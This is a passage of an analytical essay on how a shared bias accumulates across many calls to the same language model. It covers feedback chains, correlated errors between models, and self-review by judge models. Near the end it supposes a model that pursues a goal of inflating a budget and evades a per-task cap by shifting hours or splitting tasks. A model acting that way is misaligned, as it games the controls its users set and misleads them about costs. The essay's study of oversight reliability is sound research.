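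The rule also accounts for part of the upward trend in accuracy. Only about 36% of the proposals in the first phase were improvements, and the agent reverted the rest. Because the rule keeps only improvements, a thousand proposals with no common direction could still add up to a steady gain. In this project, however, the first change that the agent kept contributed 21 of the 27 points gained.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute some of the habits to the workflow and others to the model.

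| Habit | Role of the workflow | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always building on the current best design | Primary | Minor |
| Never developing designs in parallel | Primary | None |
| Adjusting settings instead of changing the structure | Moderate | Moderate |
| Making safe proposals after a bold one fails | None | Primary |
| Relying on familiar, often-cited papers | None | Primary |

The main evidence offered for the workflow is that the share of proposals modifying the program's code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% in the first phase to 76% in the second with the same model. But the agent had also been given access to research papers and new instructions that permitted code changes. The increase shows that permissions matter, as expected, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the keep-or-revert rule.

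They attribute the caution to the model because the agent stayed cautious for several proposals after a bold failure, even though the instructions allowed another bold attempt. This rules out an explicit prohibition as the cause, but the log could also explain the caution, because it showed the agent the recent failure again at each new session. A different model might have reacted more boldly to the same log, so the caution may well depend on the weights, but the weights might not produce it without the log.

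The study covers one run of one agent on one problem, and it presents the division in the table as a hypothesis to test. It is still a useful warning that thousands of steps in a long job can look alike because one rule governs them all. Such a rule is usually much easier to change than the weights.

### An experiment to separate weights from instructions

To tell whether a bias comes from the weights or the instructions, one has to vary each while keeping the other fixed. Removing the instructions is not enough, because the results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that even a question asked without instructions has its own bias.

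The builder could ask 200 people to write instructions for estimating labour without seeing each other's versions. A program would assign each version at random to 50 of the 10,000 tasks, and every call would start without memory of the others. The builder would then record how far each estimate was above or below the real hours.

If the instructions cause the whole context effect of 0.3 hours and the sampling noise is one hour, as before, the average error over all the tasks has a standard error of

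√(0.3² / 200 + 1² / 10,000) = 0.023 hours

A common bias of 0.05 hours would be 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is just enough to detect.

The experiment would also show how much the common bias matters in practice. With these numbers, if the effects of the instructions follow a bell curve, about 57% of the versions would make the estimates too high on average and 43% too low.

In the second half of the experiment, the builder would repeat the same tasks and instructions with different weights. OpenAI did something similar when it used the same two kinds of prompt to track the goblins during training. If the average error changes between two versions of a model, the change in weights caused the difference, but if the error stays the same, the tasks and the training both versions share remain possible causes. To test whether the bias extends to other roles, the builder could have the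 model write the estimates for half of the tasks and review other people's estimates for the rest.

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest running the same problem under several workflows. Because the research agent keeps a log, the test also needs some runs in which the researchers delete the record of a failed bold proposal before the agent makes its next one. If the agent then became bold again, its caution would have depended on reading about the failure. If it stayed just as cautious under every workflow, with or without the record, the weights would be the more likely source.

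## When each call reads what earlier calls wrote

So far, none of the builder's calls has had access to another call's estimate. But many scaffolds pass earlier outputs to later calls through a running log, a draft that each call revises, or a conversation between copies of the model. A deviation at one step can then carry over to the next, which changes how a bias adds up.

### How feedback changes a bias

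Suppose the scaffold shows each call the estimate for the previous task as an example. If that estimate was too high, the next one tends to be too high as well. Let x(t) be the deviation of estimate number t from the real hours:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b + noise

Here a is the share of the previous deviation that carries over, and b is the average deviation a call would produce if the previous estimate were exactly right. With separate calls, a is zero and b equals μ.

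Take b = 0.05 hours, as before. If a is 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the existing deviation and adds 0.05 hours on average, so the expected deviation levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 hours. If a is 1, none of the deviation is removed, and the expected deviation reaches 50 hours after 1,000 steps. If a exceeds 1, each step enlarges the deviation it receives, so the deviation grows without limit.

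| a | Expected deviation after 10 steps (hours) | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 1.01 | 0.52 | 8.5 | about 105,000 |

After ten steps, the last three rows differ by less than three minutes, so the builder can't tell from a short trial whether feedback will cap the bias, let it accumulate or make it grow faster and faster.

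A capped bias can still cause a large error when the outputs are added together. With a = 0.9, each of the 10,000 estimates is half an hour too high on average, so the project total is 5,000 hours too high instead of 500. The scatter of the total also grows tenfold, to about 1,040 hours, so the accumulated bias still exceeds it after roughly 436 steps. But if the calls keep revising a single figure, only the latest value matters. Its expected deviation stays at 0.5 hours with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the bias remains smaller than the scatter however many revisions follow.

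Runaway feedback amplifies early noise as well as the bias. With a = 1.1 and the builder's usual noise, the deviation grows upward in only about 59% of jobs and downward in the rest. Noise in the first few steps often determines the direction, even though the bias is present in every job.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

The best-known theorem about such chains comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates it to a posterior after seeing evidence. In the chain, every learner has the same prior. Each one sees data from the previous learner, draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, and produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that wherever the chain starts,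 the distribution of the learners' hypotheses converges to their shared prior.

For example, suppose a chain of calls has to decide whether an old letter is early or late. Each call reads only a note from the previous call, and the note points to the previous call's conclusion 80% of the time. The prior is 0.6 for "early" and 0.4 for "late". A note that points to "early" raises the probability of "early" to

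0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.857

and a note that points to "late" lowers it to 0.273. If the previous call concluded "early", the next one does so with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.740, so it switches with probability 0.260. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.390 for switching from "late" to "early". The chain settles when switches in the two directions balance. If p is the share of "early", that means 0.260p = 0.390(1 − p), so p is 0.6.

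This is the feedback equation again, with the probability of "early" in place of the deviation. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.351 and adds 0.390, so it settles at 0.390/(1 − 0.351) = 0.6. From either starting point, it is within one percentage point of 0.6 after four steps. If the notes were right 95% of the time, getting that close would take 19 steps, but the probability would still settle at 0.6.

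The chain loses the evidence, though it doesn't turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose the letter is late, and the first call reads the letter, which gives the right indication 80% of the time. That call is right 61% of the time. A call far down the chain is right 40% of the time, the same as if no call had read the letter. If a random half of the calls read the letter instead of the note, the share of right answers settles at about 53%.

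The result also depends on learners drawing from their posterior. Learners might instead always choose the more probable hypothesis, much as a model does at temperature 0. If the notes are right 80% of the time, these learners follow them, and the chain spends half its time on each answer. But if the notes are right only 55% of the time, "early" remains more probable even after a note that points to "late", so every call concludes "early" although the initial preference was only 60/40.

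### Measuring GPT-4's priors

Calls with the same weights and the same prompt are a natural substitute for identical learners. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such calls to measure GPT-4's assumptions before it receives evidence. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and gave it to the next call. They ran 100 chains of twelve steps for each task at temperature 1.

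The distributions settled after two steps for lifespans and eleven for film revenues. Their peaks matched those from earlier experiments with people, though the overall shapes sometimes differed. The method also produced dates for events that GPT-4 tended to avoid predicting directly. The median was 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

If the final distribution is GPT-4's prior, it should help predict the model's other judgments. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, and their results give this fairly weak support. When the protein turned the gene on, predictions from the measured prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein turned the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the measured prior and 0.72 for the other,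 but the measured prior had a slightly larger typical error.

A coin-flipping task shows another difficulty. GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and a program used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100%, which under the theorem would imply a prior for very lopsided coins. However, a model that just repeated the observed percentage would also end at these extremes. Once all ten flips came up heads, it would estimate 100%, and every later flip would be heads. Chance would push some chains to heads and others to tails, so every chain could end at an extreme without the chains sharing a direction.

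Language models also depart from the theorem in ordinary jobs. Zhu and Griffiths assume that GPT-4 is approximately Bayesian, which they acknowledge needs more investigation. They also used a program to generate the data between calls from a known formula, whereas most scaffolds pass on text the model wrote. The prior may also depend on how the prompt describes the problem, not only on the weights.

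### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied chains of 50 calls to the same model. The first call received a text written by a person, such as a scientific abstract, news article or social media comment, and each later call received the previous call's output. Every call in a chain had the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The team ran each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. Programs scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

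For each model, instruction and property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between the starting texts persist in full, and a slope of 0 that all texts end at the same score on average. They defined the attractor's position as the score at which the line predicts no change, and its strength as one minus the slope. This is the feedback equation with 50 calls treated as a single step. If each call keeps 90% of a difference, the strength is over 0.99. If each call keeps 99%, the slope is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, and the strength is about 0.4. An attractor that looks moderate after 50 calls may therefore be almost undetectable after one.

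All the fitted lines implied an attractor, so feedback appeared to limit the deviations instead of making them grow indefinitely. But toxicity and positivity have fixed scales, so their deviations could not have grown for long anyway. Length could have kept growing, and Mistral-7B did sometimes produce very long strings of hashtags when continuing a text, but the researchers removed these before the main analysis.

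The attractor also may not be a single point. With two Llama models, the positivity scores split into two clusters. A straight line can represent only one attractor, which may lie between the clusters, where few texts end up.

Instructions had a large effect on the strength of the attractors, which were strongest when the model continued a text, weaker when it took inspiration from one, and weakest when it rephrased one. The difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. In a separate test with Llama3-8B, the researchers asked for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", and more freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length. Five rewordings of each instruction gave similar results, so the strength depended on how much the task let the model change rather than on the exact wording.

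One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 calls to GPT-3.5, the "continue" chain had produced a tender farewell to a dead friend, and the "inspiration" chain had produced a short essay on empathy and authentic relationships. The text from the "rephrase" chain still ended the friendship and mentioned Vietnam, but in calmer language. All three chains used the same weights, and the instruction largely determined how much of the original remained.

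The direction of change also depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Testing one call would not always have predicted the outcome of a chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but by the ninth call Llama's were much less toxic. In the feedback equation, the first output depends mainly on the starting text and a, while the long-run average is b/(1 − a), so the model with the lower first output can have the higher long-run average.

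These models are old and mostly small, so the positions of their attractors are weak evidence of where current models' attractors lie. The statistical tests for a change after the first call treat 100 chains as independent, although they come from only 20 starting texts, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The clearest finding is the effect of the instructions, which held up under several variations of the experiment.

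### One unusual tool call after another

Agents create a similar chain when they use tools such as search, email or a file system, because each call reads the results of earlier ones. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 such tasks three times each. For each task, he defined the standard tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, he excluded runs by models from the same family as the one he was assessing. A call to any other tool counted as a deviation.

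Lee examined 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls from the 22.5% of model-task combinations in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call was off the path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The increase was 24.7 points in failing runs and 20.7 in successful ones. A general tendency to use unusual tools in one run does not explain the increase, because the statistical model allowed each run its own average rate.

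The effect Lee describes as self-reinforcing fades quickly. If 18.1% is the chance of an off-path call after an ordinary one, and only the previous call matters, the long-run rate is 0.181/(1 − 0.227), or 23.4%. One off-path call raises the chance two steps later by only about 5 points. With the same baseline, the coefficients for failing and successful runs would give long-run rates of 24.0% and 22.8%. That difference amounts to about a quarter of a call over twenty calls, so it can explain little of why some runs fail.

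Part of the increase may have causes other than feedback. An agent that runs into a problem may need several unusual tool calls in a row to investigate it, whether or not the first call affects the second. Agents also retried the same tool after about 47% of errors. A direct test would have to insert an off-path call into randomly chosen runs. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but he hasn't tried it.

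The runs he compared had the same weights and initial instructions, so sampling must have introduced most of the differences between them, and the growing transcript could then preserve those differences. Runs can also leave the path in different ways. One might search the web too much and another might edit the wrong file, but the measure treats both as the same kind of deviation.

### A bias that corrects itself

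Feedback can also reduce a bias. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) showed two small models 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked for 64 more from the same distribution. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven averages between −50 and 50.

The first number that Llama-3.1-8B produced was often too low.

| True average | Average first number after 64 random numbers | Average first number after 64 of the model's own numbers |
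|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

As the model continued the list, the numbers moved back towards the true average, sometimes overshot it, and then settled near it. Qwen-2.5-7B behaved similarly, with smaller errors at the start.

The last column comes from a second round, in which the researchers gave the model only its own 64 numbers and asked for more. The first new number was closer to the true average in five of the seven conditions but further away at 30 and −30. Yan and colleagues think the model is less certain how to interpret text it didn't write, so it relies more on its prior until its own text accumulates. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only lists of numbers from two small models, and the researchers say free text may not behave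 the same way.

Separate calls could therefore be worse than connected ones for a job that takes many calls. Suppose a scaffold needed 10,000 numbers with an average of zero and asked Llama for one number per call. Every number would be a first number, and the total would be about 96,000 too low. If the scaffold asked for 64 numbers per call, most of them would come after the correction.

### Groups that settle on one word

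When several agents talk to each other, the group can develop a preference that none of its members showed at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each encounter, two agents each choose one of two words, such as "her" and "his". They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and all the agents in a group use the same model.

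Simulating large groups directly would have been too expensive, so the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated the game with those probabilities. They tested eleven word pairs with four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had. Some groups whose agents had no initial preference nearly always agreed on the same word, and others settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. For "her" and "his", all four models started almost neutral, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents tended to settle on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

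Agents that test as neutral can still produce a biased group because the initial test covers only the empty memory, which is one of 1,365 possible memories. A model might choose both words equally often at first but give up one of them more readily after a mismatch. That tendency is in the weights from the beginning, but it can't be detected in a call with no history.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance that the group settled on "African" was 59.9% with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and, to three significant figures, 100% with a thousand. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed that preference. Two of the Llama word pairs were exceptions, because large groups often failed to agree.

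The feedback equation suggests why group size matters. With a = 1.1, the builder's bias determined the direction in only 59% of jobs because of early noise. If the noise averages out over ten agents, that share rises to 76%, and with a hundred agents to 99%. The naming game follows different rules, and 1.1 is an arbitrary value, so the close match to GPT-4o's percentages is a coincidence. But in both cases, a large group averages out the early noise that can decide the outcome in a small one.

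The game is a good example of agents converging strongly on a word that none of them was aiming for. However, their instructions tell them to maximize their points, which they can do only by matching their partners. The pressure to agree therefore comes from the game, while the model's responses to its memories influence which word wins. Flint and colleagues also consider the accumulation of memories crucial to the result.

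### Separating the weights from the record

The text that passes between calls, whether a transcript, a draft or five remembered encounters, is memory in the sense defined at the start. This text can therefore push a connected job in a consistent direction even though the weights never change. In the goblin case, by contrast, training on earlier outputs changed the weights.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents professional tasks along with irrelevant notes about the user's private life. A note that the user skims novels might lead the agent to choose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a product catalogue. Across eight models, slanted notes like this worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers refined the scenarios to produce the largest effect, so these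 are worst cases. When they moved the notes to scenarios the notes weren't written for, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 59% for GPT-5.4. If every call in a job read the same notes, their effect would add up like that of the builder's shared prompt.

The influence of the record is easier to rule out when feedback caps the deviation. In a telephone chain with a strong attractor, the starting text hardly affects the final scores, so the attractor's position must come from the weights and the instruction. But that position is b/(1 − a), so the bias of a single call, b, can't be calculated from the position alone. A final deviation of 0.5 hours could come from b = 0.05 with a = 0.9, or from b = 0.25 with a = 0.5.

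The builder can measure a and b separately by controlling what each call reads. For a random half of the 10,000 tasks, the scaffold shows the real hours of the previous task in place of the model's estimate, and for the other half it shows the real hours plus one. The difference between the average errors in the two halves is a, with a standard error of about 0.02. The average error in the first half is b, with a standard error of about 0.015 hours, small enough to detect a bias of 0.05 hours. This design removes the influence of earlier outputs, but b still includes the effect of any instructions that all the calls share.

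## Whether changing the model removes the bias

In the experiments so far, the builder varied the input to a single model. Another test is to keep the tasks and prompts fixed and change the model. If the drift exists because every call runs on the same weights, giving different tasks to different models should reduce it.

### The replacement test

A model's bias μ can be written as γ + δ, where γ is common to all models and δ is specific to that model. The builder now divides the 10,000 tasks evenly among 15 models. If γ is zero and the δs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 hours, they partly cancel. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.05/√15 = 0.013 hours, so the drift is typically about 130 hours instead of 500. If every δ is zero and γ is 0.05 hours, the drift stays at 500 hours however many models the builder uses.

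A drift that persists in the test could still come from the weights, because 15 separately trained models may all have learned to overestimate. In that case, even calls running on different weights would share a bias, whereas the claim about fixed weights only requires a shared bias among calls running on the same weights. γ also includes any prompt effect common to all the models, so a thorough test would vary the prompts too.

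### Fifteen models estimating quantities

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) came close to running this test in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each problem about 350 times. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten and kept its sign, so an estimate ten times too high counts as +1.

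All 15 models had a positive average error, although for five of them it was too close to zero to be sure of the sign. Pooling the models did not shrink the bias, whereas pooling 15 independent biases would have shrunk it by a factor of 3.87. In a second set of runs with a revised prompt, pooling shrank the bias by a factor of only 1.04. On these problems, nearly all of the common bias was γ.

Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. The researchers found a range of rates at which the error, measured in powers of ten, falls with each tenfold increase in the true value. At a rate of 0.3, which is within that range, a model puts a true value of 1,000 about ten times too high and a true value of four billion about ten times too low. A job that estimates only small quantities would therefore accumulate overestimates with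 any of these models. People's estimates also move towards the middle of the range, so the pattern may be an ordinary response to uncertainty and have little to do with language model training.

Changing the model had a larger effect on the errors on individual problems. The errors in two answers to the same problem correlated at 0.91 when both answers came from one model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. If all the models' errors have the same variance, about 59% of that variance is shared across models, 31% is specific to one model but recurs whenever it answers that problem, and 9% is sampling noise. Other models therefore share about two thirds of the error variance that a model repeats.

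These models were small by current standards and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the proportions may differ for stronger models. All the models were also given the same prompts, which came in only two versions.

Correcting the estimates with true values removed the shared bias, which adding models had not done. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from the estimates to the true values on nine tenths of the problems and used it to correct the estimates for the rest. This removed the overall bias but left the errors on individual problems, so accuracy improved by only a few per cent. But the overall bias is the error that adds up in the builder's total, so using the real hours from a large enough sample of finished tasks could improve that total more than adding 14 models.

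### Fifteen models answering legal questions

When Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. (Depending on how the researchers averaged, questions that only one model failed may push the 87% up, since a single model always agrees with itself.)

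A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models can collectively produce the right answers, but that voting doesn't help because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

The 98.4% is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time. The vote also did better than the comparison with Gemini suggests, since it beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average of 0.746. Part of its shortfall comes from giving the weakest models the same weight as the strongest. Correlated errors still lowered its accuracy considerably, as 15 independent models with that average accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of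 the time.

The pattern also appears in a much larger collection of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that had both answered a question wrongly. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

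When different models choose the same wrong options, that does not show that their errors go in the same direction, and neither does one model repeating its errors. Among the studies that swapped models, the one on Fermi problems is much better evidence about drift because it kept the signs of the errors, which show whether estimates were too high or too low.

### Replacing only the uncertain answers

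Some systems use a second model only when the first gives different answers to the same question. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 questions about short videos. The best run scored 80.2%, and a vote over the three runs scored 77.4%. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 31 questions on which the runs disagreed, the score rose to 82.0%. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, the same method scored 1.4 points higher than the best run.

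This method switches models on the questions where a repeated bias is least likely to be the problem. If Gemini gives the same wrong answer three times, the question never reaches Claude. Claude also received still images instead of the video, so the gain may not come from its different weights. Giving Claude 48 images per clip instead of 24 lowered the score to 78.4%, a drop larger than the gain from adding Claude.

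### Model families

Two models with different names may still have a lot in common, because developers often release a family of models with similar designs and training data, or make several models by further training one base model. If these shared origins matter, related models should have more errors in common than unrelated ones.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated samples from one model, models of different sizes from one family, and models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes two judges with the same base model and the same further training but different random seeds.

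| Correlation between errors | Same weights | Same family or base model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | No clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 |
| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Bugaud | Not measured | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Not measured | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.24 |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so comparisons across rows mean little. In both studies that measured the effect of switching models, it reduced the correlation substantially, so identical weights do add to the correlation. In Liu's comparison, switching to any other model produced most of the reduction, and choosing one from a different family added little. In every row, unrelated models remained considerably correlated.

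Bugaud tried to limit the influence of large families of models by letting each family vote internally and then cast one vote. In one test, the best model got 2.5% of the questions right where an ordinary weighted vote got them wrong. Family voting scored 26% on these questions, which added about 0.65 points to the overall score. But it also lost 1.5 points on the easy questions, which made up almost half of the test, and this cancelled the gain. A version that gave stronger families more weight gained 0.49 points on this test but lost 0.60 on another, where the largest family was particularly good at reading text in images.

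Company names are an even rougher guide to whether two models share errors. On the 71-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than others of similar accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On the larger leaderboard, company and design mattered more than accuracy. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both failed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A builder who bought both services might get nearly the same weights from each.

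Manrique and colleagues also report that their models cluster by ability and not by company. But they measured how often two models gave the same answer, right or wrong, and accurate models often agree just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions. When they corrected for this and compared 130 models across developers, they still found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose.

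### Telling the causes apart

Shared errors can have at least five causes, and most studies of finished models vary several of them at once.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Identical weights | Two calls to one model, against one call each to two models trained from the same base |
| A common base model | Two models from one base, against two from different bases that had the same later training |
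| Overlapping text | Two models trained from scratch on the same text, against two trained on separate halves of it |
| Similar training methods | Two base models before and after both go through the same kind of further training |
| Misleading questions | The models against people, or a question against a version without the trap |

The two judges that differed only in their random seed shared both a base model and further training, so their extra correlation of 0.12 to 0.15 is an upper estimate of what the base model contributed, at least for that pair. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. That suggests the later training matters, but instruction-trained models may also share more of their training examples. Separating the effect of overlapping text would require training models from scratch, which is expensive,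 and the studies here worked mostly with existing models.

Misleading questions are the most awkward cause because they make models with nothing special in common look alike. Of the five legal questions that all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested doctrine, and two had a "both" or "none" option as the right answer. Liu describes subtler cases among science questions, such as a quantity that every model reported in the textbook's usual unit. Students taught from the same textbooks might well make that mistake too.

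In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the signed errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping data, training on human feedback and similar designs as reasons. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors can correlate strongly even when their forecasts vary independently. Suppose two forecasters put every event near 50%, varying independently by about ten points, and each event has a 50% chance of happening. Their errors would correlate at about 0.96, because most of the variation in both comes from the shared outcomes.

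One way to correct for tempting wrong options is to use the other models as a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares a pair's agreement with how often the remaining models' wrong answers match on the same question. This can reveal that two models are unusually close. However, it also subtracts agreement caused by misconceptions that all the models picked up from the same text, so it can't distinguish a question that would fool anyone from one that fools only language models. Making that distinction would require answers from people.

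### A model that reviews its own work

Many scaffolds have one call produce a piece of work and another call to the same model review it. If the second call shares the first one's errors, the review is less reliable than it appears. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade another's. A wrong answer passes whenever the judge would have given the same wrong answer. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own company the most. The overlap in errors is largest when the judge and the author are the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, repeated its simulated vote in more than 99% of cases. If a second Claude call checked each vote by making its own prediction from the same profile, it would reject almost none.

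Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models that marked other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The comparison covered 39 models. After controlling for accuracy, the study found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of its 7-billion-parameter relative's answers correct, compared with 67% of the larger Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). The study is correlational, but it suggests that excluding a judge's own answers from an evaluation doesn't make the judge impartial.

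Self-review also did poorly at picking the best of several attempts. Liu had Qwen3-235B produce twelve solutions to each problem and then score them. Choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than a vote among the twelve on five of seven tests, equally well on one, and 0.1 points better on the other. On a competition with 30 problems, self-scoring got 30% right and the vote got 37%. A panel of models that each solved the problem afresh picked a correct solution 57% of the time, the most possible with those twelve attempts. But the panel differed from self-scoring in method as well as weights, so isolating the effect of self-review would require a different model of similar ability to score the same twelve solutions.

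### Whether reviewing is different enough

A reviewer with the same weights as the author may still catch faults the author missed, because it reads a different context. It is given the finished work and told to look for faults, and many faults are easier to recognize than to avoid. The same weights may also produce different tendencies in writing and reviewing, and in the proof-checking test described earlier, varied prompts did better than one repeated prompt.

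How much a model's review of its own work helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them careless slips and half misconceptions. On review it catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions, because the same misconceptions affect the review. This halves the number of errors, but 45 of the remaining 50 are misconceptions, and a second review would catch only about five of those. If the misconceptions tend to produce errors in one direction, the reviewed work has fewer errors, but a larger share of them are in that direction.

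Asking a model to revise its answer without giving it new information seems to correct little of the error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models revise their estimates after seeing only their own previous answers, the average error fell by only roughly 1%, even though the models changed their answers enough to nearly double the spread between answers to the same problem.

A reviewer can also have more influence on the final bias than the author. Suppose the builder's reviewer accepts any estimate within an hour of its own, and the scaffold asks for new estimates until one passes. If the reviewer's own estimates are always too high by r hours, the accepted estimates are too high by roughly 0.3μ + 0.7r on average, where μ is the author's bias. With an unbiased reviewer, the drift over 10,000 tasks falls from 500 hours to about 150. With a reviewer that shares the author's bias of 0.05 hours,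 it stays at 500. That reviewer would still seem to work well if judged by typical errors, because it rejects the most extreme estimates and so reduces the scatter of a single step from 1.04 hours to about 0.55. With less scatter and the same bias, the accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated scatter after about 120 steps instead of 436.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps to the extent that its errors differ from the original model's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), replacing a single judge with a two-stage check gained 10 points where the check's errors resembled the judge's least, and only 3 points where they resembled them most. This result is only suggestive because it comes from six arrangements. Models from different families did not always have less similar errors, since a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors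 than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

A different reviewer may also inherit the same mistake from the context. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on models that write and test software, points out that even a mixed group of models judges the result against a specification it did not write. If the builder's specification leaves out the time needed to clear the site, a reviewer from any company can approve an estimate with the same omission.

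The builder can measure a reviewer's bias before relying on the reviewer. For a few thousand finished tasks, the scaffold would show the reviewer estimates that are one hour too high for a random half and one hour too low for the rest, without indicating which. An unbiased reviewer would reject both kinds equally often, while one that shares the author's tendency to overestimate would reject more of the low estimates. Running the same test on a second model would show whether it is less biased.

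## What a shared bias can and cannot do in place of a goal

A bias and a goal can produce the same total. The builder's 500 extra hours might come from a model that slightly overestimates every task or from one that is trying to inflate the budget, and we can't tell which from the sum alone. We can tell them apart by blocking the inflation, because only a system with a goal will try another way to achieve it.

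### Meeting an obstacle

Suppose the builder's budget form now caps each labour figure. A model with only a bias keeps entering high figures, and the total falls by whatever the cap removes. A model that aims for a large budget moves the lost hours into the allowance for delays, or splits a task in two so that each half fits under the cap.

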